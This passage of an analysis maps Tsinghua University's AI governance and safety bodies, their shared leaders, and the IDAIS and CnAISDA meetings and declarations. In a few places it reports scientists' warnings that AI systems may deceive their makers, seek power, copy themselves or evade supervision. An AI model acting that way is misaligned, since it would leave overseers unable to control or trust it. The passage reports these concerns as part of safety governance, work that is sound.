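| Meeting | Date | Main subject of the statement | Signatories from Tsinghua |
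|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance | Yao, Zhang |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | Yao, Xue, Fu, He Tianxing, Tang Jie; Zhang uncertain |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their makers | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu, Xu Wei, He |
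| London | 17–19 April 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao and Zhang, possibly others |

The names for the first four meetings come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Its Venice list omits Zhang, but another IDAIS directory lists him as a signatory, and he certainly attended the meeting. For London, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang as signatories.

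Xu Wei and He Tianxing belong to the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), the computer science institute that Yao leads. Tang Jie is a Tsinghua professor and was also chief scientist of the AI company Zhipu. Fu, the founding chair of CISS, signed without giving an affiliation. Zhang is the only signatory listed under AIR. Hang Li signed in Beijing as ByteDance's head of research but is now a chief scientist at AIR.

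The scientists' demands became more specific over time. In Oxford they called for global coordination in general terms. Five months later in Beijing, they wanted to prohibit AI that could copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice they called for international agreements for emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research on how to verify safety claims by developers and states.

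By the Shanghai meeting, they were arguing that some AI systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' control. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations and for monitoring before and after release. They also wanted an international body to coordinate standards and check compliance with red lines.

In Beijing and Shanghai, the participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS, the organiser, reports that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines. An official risks little by welcoming a proposal at a meeting, but their response does show that they listened to the scientists. The Shanghai meeting was conveniently timed, ending a day before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) opened in the city. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes how the conference had become a gathering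 point for workshops and policy talks.

### The London declaration

The London meeting, at the Royal Society, dealt with what terrorists, criminals and lone individuals could do with AI. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) begins by arguing that AI increases both the number of people who can cause harm and the amount of harm they can cause.

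The signatories put cyberattacks first because they thought them the more urgent danger. They predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and thought some damage was already likely. Frontier systems could by then find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. The prediction's April 2027 deadline makes it easier to check than most warnings about AI, though its reference to "certain" state-level capabilities is open to interpretation.

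The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyberattack capability. A model that crossed one would have to be tested before release, and the developer might have to delay its wide release. In the meantime, network defenders would get early access so that they could fix the weaknesses the model found. The signatories wanted a legal compact to set these rules because they didn't think voluntary commitments were enough. I-AIIG had made a similar complaint five months earlier.

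The signatories expected the danger in biology to develop more slowly. In two years, frontier AI systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. By mid-2025 the systems could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. That is not the same as enabling a novice to make a dangerous virus, and the signatories wrote only that AI "may" put such capabilities within reach of new people in the near future. They recommended compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and independent tests of how much a model helps people misuse biology.

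Open-weight models pose a particular problem because anyone can download and run them, and developers can't recall them. The signatories suggested removing the most dangerous biological material from the training data. They admitted that this would not be a lasting solution by itself, but said it could slow the spread of dangerous knowledge while researchers develop better safeguards. The recommendation matters in China, where leading developers such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights.

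The official Chinese translation differs from the English in places. In English, states should "commit to prevention efforts", while in Chinese they should commit to working together on prevention. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. Neither difference changes the recommendations much, but even scientists who agree on a text can end up with two versions of it. CISS and Brookings were trying to expose this problem with their glossaries.

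### Scientists' talks and security talks

IDAIS and the CISS dialogue with Brookings are both unofficial and have covered loss of control over AI, but their participants differ. Most IDAIS participants are computer scientists from several countries, joined by some governance experts and company staff. Sam Bowman of the American AI company Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement. The Brookings dialogue has two national teams that include security scholars and former officials.

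IDAIS mainly covers what AI systems can do and what their developers must do before releasing them, while CISS focuses more on how states use AI and how they might misread each other. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts “Symposium on Artificial Intelligence, Security, and Governance* (2025) lists armed conflict, international peace and measures to build confidence between states among the themes of another CISS meeting, in October 2025.

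An IDAIS meeting ends with one public statement signed by people from both countries, while CISS and Brookings published glossaries with their separate definitions side by side. A joint statement is good evidence that prominent Chinese and Western scientists share a concern, but they may still disagree about what a phrase such as "red line" would require in practice. The glossaries are more useful to an official who has to draft an agreement.

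### Which body is the technical arm?

IIIS is the best candidate for Tsinghua's technical arm for AI safety, if the university has one. Yao was its dean as of June 2026 and also headed the university's College of AI. At a workshop in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, he presented a Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and on automating the evaluation of frontier AI. Xu Wei, the deputy head of IIIS, also spoke about safety benchmarking there. IIIS co-hosted the workshop without AIR, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

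Human testers can try only a limited number of tasks and attacks on each new model, and developers release models quickly. An automated system can run far more tests and repeat them on the next version, although it will miss dangers that its designers didn't think to test for. Yao argued that safety depends on open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. By that standard, outsiders need to see the team's tests and results before they can judge the work.

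Yao divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means that people think less well as they come to rely on AI. Later that month, in *People's Daily*, Xue listed the same first two categories but put disruption of society third. An evaluation team can test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or evade supervision, but cognitive erosion is much harder to test in a laboratory because it would show up in the users, perhaps after years.

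The College of AI is newer and has a broader purpose. The university established it in April 2024 to pursue breakthroughs in the foundations and architecture of AI and to train students, according to the college. Yao said a year later that it had begun by appointing AI specialists from elsewhere in the university as adjunct professors. Its safety work includes a paper on large models that was selected for a talk at the 2025 ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The college's *Latest News* describes the paper as a move from "shallow alignment" to "deliberate consideration", which suggests getting a model to reason about a dangerous request instead of refusing automatically. In March 2026 Fynn Heide, head of the Safe AI Forum, led a delegation to the college for a seminar on AI safety with Yao and other experts.

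Tsinghua has since added the 清智人工智能安全枢纽, or Qingzhi AI Safety Hub. On 21 July 2026 the university announced that the hub had held its launch ceremony together with an international symposium on AI safety. Some English accounts may call it a "security" hub, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. It could also be confused with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a separate organisation that Yao heads and that co-hosted the 2025 IDAIS meeting. The announcement's title doesn't name the hub's parent institute or director, so it would be premature to treat the hub as part of IIIS, let alone AIR.

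## Shared people, shared events and who does what

Six people account for much of the confusion between the four bodies. The date beside each post in the table is the latest for which a staff list, biography or study shows the person holding it.

| Person | Schwarzman College | I-AIIG | CISS | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Dean (July 2026) | Dean (July 2026) | Academic committee (undated) | – |
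| Fu Ying | – | Honorary president (October 2024) | Founding chair (February 2025) | – |
| Xiao Qian | – | Vice dean (December 2026) | Deputy director (December 2026) | – |
| Andrew Yao | – | Academic committee, listed first (August 2026) | – | – |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | – | Academic committee (August 2026) | – | Founding dean (June 2026) |
| Dong Ting | – | – | Fellow (December 2026) | – |

Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026) lists both of Xue's deanships. Xiao has a third job outside the four bodies, as dean of Tsinghua's Office of International Affairs, according to CISS. She could therefore meet a foreign delegation on behalf of the university, the policy institute or the security centre.

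Fu's title at I-AIIG may be out of date. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, called her the institute's honorary president, but in December 2025 I-AIIG's leadership page listed only a dean and two vice deans. She may have given up the title, or the institute may leave honorary posts off that page. It is safer to call her the founding chair of CISS, the title given in Fu (2025), *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*.

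### How much each post means

Xue runs I-AIIG, and Xiao helps to run both I-AIIG and CISS. A seat on I-AIIG's Academic Committee involves much less. Elmgren and Guest presume that the committee is advisory, and its membership supports this. It includes Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Gao Wen, who in 2024 was director of Peng Cheng Lab, a state-backed laboratory with close military links. Russell's seat doesn't show that he manages a Tsinghua institute, and Gao's doesn't show that I-AIIG does military research. Zhang's seat is equally weak evidence that I-AIIG and AIR work together.

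Xue sits on the CISS committee, but his title changes with the setting. CISS's *XUE Lan* describes him as dean of Schwarzman College and doesn't mention I-AIIG, although I-AIIG's subject is much closer to the centre's work on AI. Speaking at an event is even weaker evidence of an institutional tie than a committee seat, since hosts often invite outsiders.

Xue, Yao and Zhang all co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme AI risks and have posts at I-AIIG, but that doesn't make a paper with 25 authors an I-AIIG project. The four people from Tsinghua who signed the IDAIS red lines in Beijing in March 2024 (Yao, Zhang, Xue and Fu) also all had I-AIIG titles by that October. I-AIIG is the one place where all of Tsinghua's best-known figures on AI risk have had a formal position, though most of them work mainly elsewhere.

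Some of the overlap involves less well-known people. In 2023 I-AIIG published an article by Zhu Rongsheng and Chen Qi on whether power or security drives American AI policy towards China. CISS lists Chen as a deputy director and Zhu as a non-resident fellow, and the topic would have suited CISS just as well.

### CnAISDA, the network based at Tsinghua

Several of the same people helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. I-AIIG organised the event with Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Xue chaired it and Yao gave a speech, according to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Fu promoted the network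 at another event in Paris, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
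- two bodies under the industry ministry: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is a think tank, and the China Center for Information Industry Development

Tsinghua as a whole is the member of CnAISDA. I-AIIG, CISS and IIIS take part through the university, while AIR and Schwarzman College have no listed role. Tsinghua is clearly the centre of the network. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's address and telephone number were both at the university. Singer, Elmgren and Guest thought that Yao, Xue and Fu might form part of a secretariat if CnAISDA created one.

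The comparison with foreign institutes is only partly right. Britain set up its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests models for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA. They concluded that its main job was to represent China in talks abroad and that it wasn't set up to test frontier models itself. That October, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), said CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget.

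Some CnAISDA members test models, including CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory. A foreign institute that wants to compare test results could therefore find the right people through CnAISDA, but a member would have to do the comparison. This arrangement also spares the government from choosing among the groups in Beijing and Shanghai that had apparently been bidding during 2024 to become China's AI safety institute.

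CnAISDA has also tried to influence Chinese companies. At WAIC in July 2025 it put its name to a slightly expanded version of the safety commitments that 17 of them had signed in December 2024. DeepSeek signed the original commitments but not the expanded version. CnAISDA is a network with no staff or enforcement powers, so it can't do much about that.

Its English and Chinese names differ. The English name puts "safety" before "development" and uses the word "association", while the Chinese name reverses the order and uses a word meaning "network". Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. But I-AIIG's English headline about the launch put development first, so the translation may simply not have been settled.

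### Two events on 18 July 2026

On 18 July 2026, I-AIIG held a public forum at WAIC in Shanghai, and CnAISDA held a closed workshop there that evening. Most of the people in the table were involved in at least one of the two events.

More than 300 people attended the forum in person. I-AIIG and the hub it runs with the United Nations University organised it with the International AI Governance Association. The supporters were mostly UN agencies, plus China Telecom's research institute and a Chinese committee on science diplomacy. Yang Bin gave the opening address for the university. Xue, as dean of I-AIIG, presented the draft World AI Capacity Index and chaired a discussion whose speakers included a former president of Mongolia. Alexander De Croo, head of the UN Development Programme, gave the keynote.

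Xiao moderated the opening session and a roundtable on how international organisations could coordinate rules. I-AIIG billed her only as its vice dean, though she has also represented CISS in its dialogue with Brookings. One of her panellists was Andrew Forrest, founder of the Minderoo Foundation, which had helped to pay for that dialogue. This doesn't mean that Minderoo funds I-AIIG.

The workshop had more than 70 participants and covered frontier AI and critical infrastructure. CnAISDA organised it, and I-AIIG, CISS, IIIS and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies co-hosted. According to I-AIIG, the guests included members of delegations from the United Kingdom, the United States, India and other countries, as well as science officials from foreign embassies.

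Yao opened the workshop under his titles at IIIS and Tsinghua's school of AI. Xue again appeared as dean of I-AIIG and spoke about assessing national AI capability, probably the same index he had shown at the forum. Xu Wei spoke for IIIS on safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai laboratory presented a "maturity model", a scale for judging how well developed an organisation's AI safety work is. Participants then discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards and what AI safety institutions should do.

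CISS co-hosted the meeting, but none of the named speakers appeared under a CISS title. The clearest sign of its involvement is that I-AIIG's online account of the meeting lists Dong Ting as one of two reviewers. This is presumably the CISS fellow, who specialises in technology and maritime security according to CISS's *Dong Ting*. If so, a CISS researcher reviewed I-AIIG's account of a meeting held by a third organisation.

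Neither Schwarzman College nor AIR was a named host of either event. Xue was at both, but that didn't make the college a participant, and Xiao's role at the forum didn't make CISS one.

AIR has supported this kind of event before. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), which hosted the 2023 International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, lists AIR among the forum's 15 supporting bodies, along with CISS, I-AIIG and four other Tsinghua bodies. The forum had a session on frontier AI safety, with participants from Anthropic and elsewhere. But AIR's place on the list is weak evidence about its research, because supporting a conference may involve little more than lending it a name, and so many Tsinghua bodies are listed.

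### A division of labour or one network?

These connections could mean that Tsinghua has divided the work sensibly, with Schwarzman College teaching, I-AIIG studying policy, CISS handling security and AIR developing technology. They could also mean that a small group of well-connected people uses whichever title suits the occasion, and that the separate names make the group look larger than it is.

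Elmgren and Guest reviewed public sources to decide which Chinese institutions foreign governments should talk to. They looked for work like that of the American and British AI safety institutes and sorted it into three areas: technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation. I-AIIG was among their five most promising counterparts, but only for international cooperation. CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence qualified in all three.

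The paper leaves CISS off its list because AI governance was only one of CISS's four research directions. But it also says that CISS had a "high degree of staff overlap" with I-AIIG, naming Fu and Xiao, and that CISS might be a promising contact too. The paper has no separate section for AIR or Schwarzman College.

The recommendation distinguished I-AIIG from CISS by subject, not by personnel. A British official who wrote to I-AIIG about loss of control, as it advised, might well have ended up talking to Xiao, as might one who wrote to CISS instead. The advice is also dated, because Elmgren and Guest wrote it four months before CnAISDA existed. Foreign safety institutes now have a formal contact point, which is also at Tsinghua.

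The staff overlap is smaller below the senior posts. CISS's December 2026 list has 33 names, including non-resident fellows, and only Xiao's entry mentions a post at I-AIIG. Others may have ties that the list omits, as Chen and Zhu's article suggests. But the list also includes a maritime strategist from Peking University, an economist at a state bank and Alibaba's head of policy research, so it would be odd to describe the whole group as I-AIIG under another name.

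CISS negotiates over terms and crises with American and European experts, while much of I-AIIG's work is unrelated to security or extreme risk. At the July forum, I-AIIG introduced a series on how China uses AI in education, finance, government services and transport, and Elmgren and Guest noted its earlier research on promoting the country's AI industry.

The four bodies therefore do divide most of the work between them. Schwarzman College and AIR could each carry on almost unchanged if Xue and Zhang lost interest in AI safety. The network account fits much better for one activity, discussing the risks of frontier AI with foreigners. The same five or six people appear for I-AIIG, CISS, CnAISDA and IDAIS in these discussions, and the subjects have converged as CISS has moved from weapons towards loss of control.

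I-AIIG, CISS and CnAISDA have overlapping leadership, so if all three endorse a red line, that is much weaker evidence of wide Chinese agreement than endorsements from three institutions with separate leaders. An endorsement from the Shanghai laboratory or from DeepSeek would add more evidence.

### How independent are they of the Chinese state?

All four bodies belong to Tsinghua, so none is independent in the way a privately funded think tank in Washington is. Singer and colleagues point out that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national objectives. Academics are also one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach China's leadership.

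Ties to the government are closest around CnAISDA. I-AIIG says that the major institutions established CnAISDA with the government's support, and Fu has said something similar. By October 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed that support. Xue had chaired a science ministry advisory body that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a requirement that AI always remain under human control. CISS does commissioned work for ministries. People with these connections are unlikely to contradict Beijing openly on a sensitive matter.

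But there is also good evidence that they weren't simply carrying out instructions. Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to scientists who had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s, and to experts who took up the idea of a safety institute from Britain and the United States. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Max Tegmark raised the possibility. A month later, Yao told an audience in Shanghai that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. Chinese policy at the time focused mainly on economic growth and controlling content.

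Singer and colleagues describe the group behind CnAISDA as a minority within Chinese AI policy. They think the government supported CnAISDA largely to gain a place in international discussions, while the experts wanted to reduce the risks of AI. The experts may also have influenced the leadership. In April 2025 a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, warned of "unprecedented risks" from AI and called for technical monitoring and emergency response. The timing is consistent with the experts' influence, but officials had other sources of advice, so the experts' part is hard to isolate.

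I-AIIG and CISS seem to be policy advocates that work with the state's permission. They can raise a danger before the government does and propose ways to deal with it. A proposal from Xue or Xiao is therefore worth taking seriously as a sign of what Beijing might consider, but it isn't an official offer. Their silence on a subject is harder to interpret, because it could mean that they agree with the government, have no interest in it or think it unwise to speak.

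AIR and Schwarzman College are under the same university leadership, but the question matters less for them because neither claims to speak for China on AI safety. The table also includes CnAISDA and IIIS because much of the work that outsiders attribute to the four bodies belongs to one of these two.

| Body | Work on AI | Mainly for | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzman College | Occasional talks; room for student projects | Master's students | Graduates, events |
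| I-AIIG | Policy research and international cooperation | Chinese policymakers, UN agencies, academics | Reports, a draft index, forums |
| CISS | Military AI, crisis risks and, increasingly, frontier AI | Chinese ministries, foreign security experts | Dialogues, glossaries, essays |
| AIR | Applied technical research | Industry and science | Technical research, joint centres with companies |
| IIIS | Safety benchmarks and automated evaluation, among other computer science | Researchers and model testers | Tests, technical papers |
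| CnAISDA | Contact between Chinese institutions and foreign AI safety institutes | Foreign counterparts, the Chinese government | Workshops, statements, company commitments |
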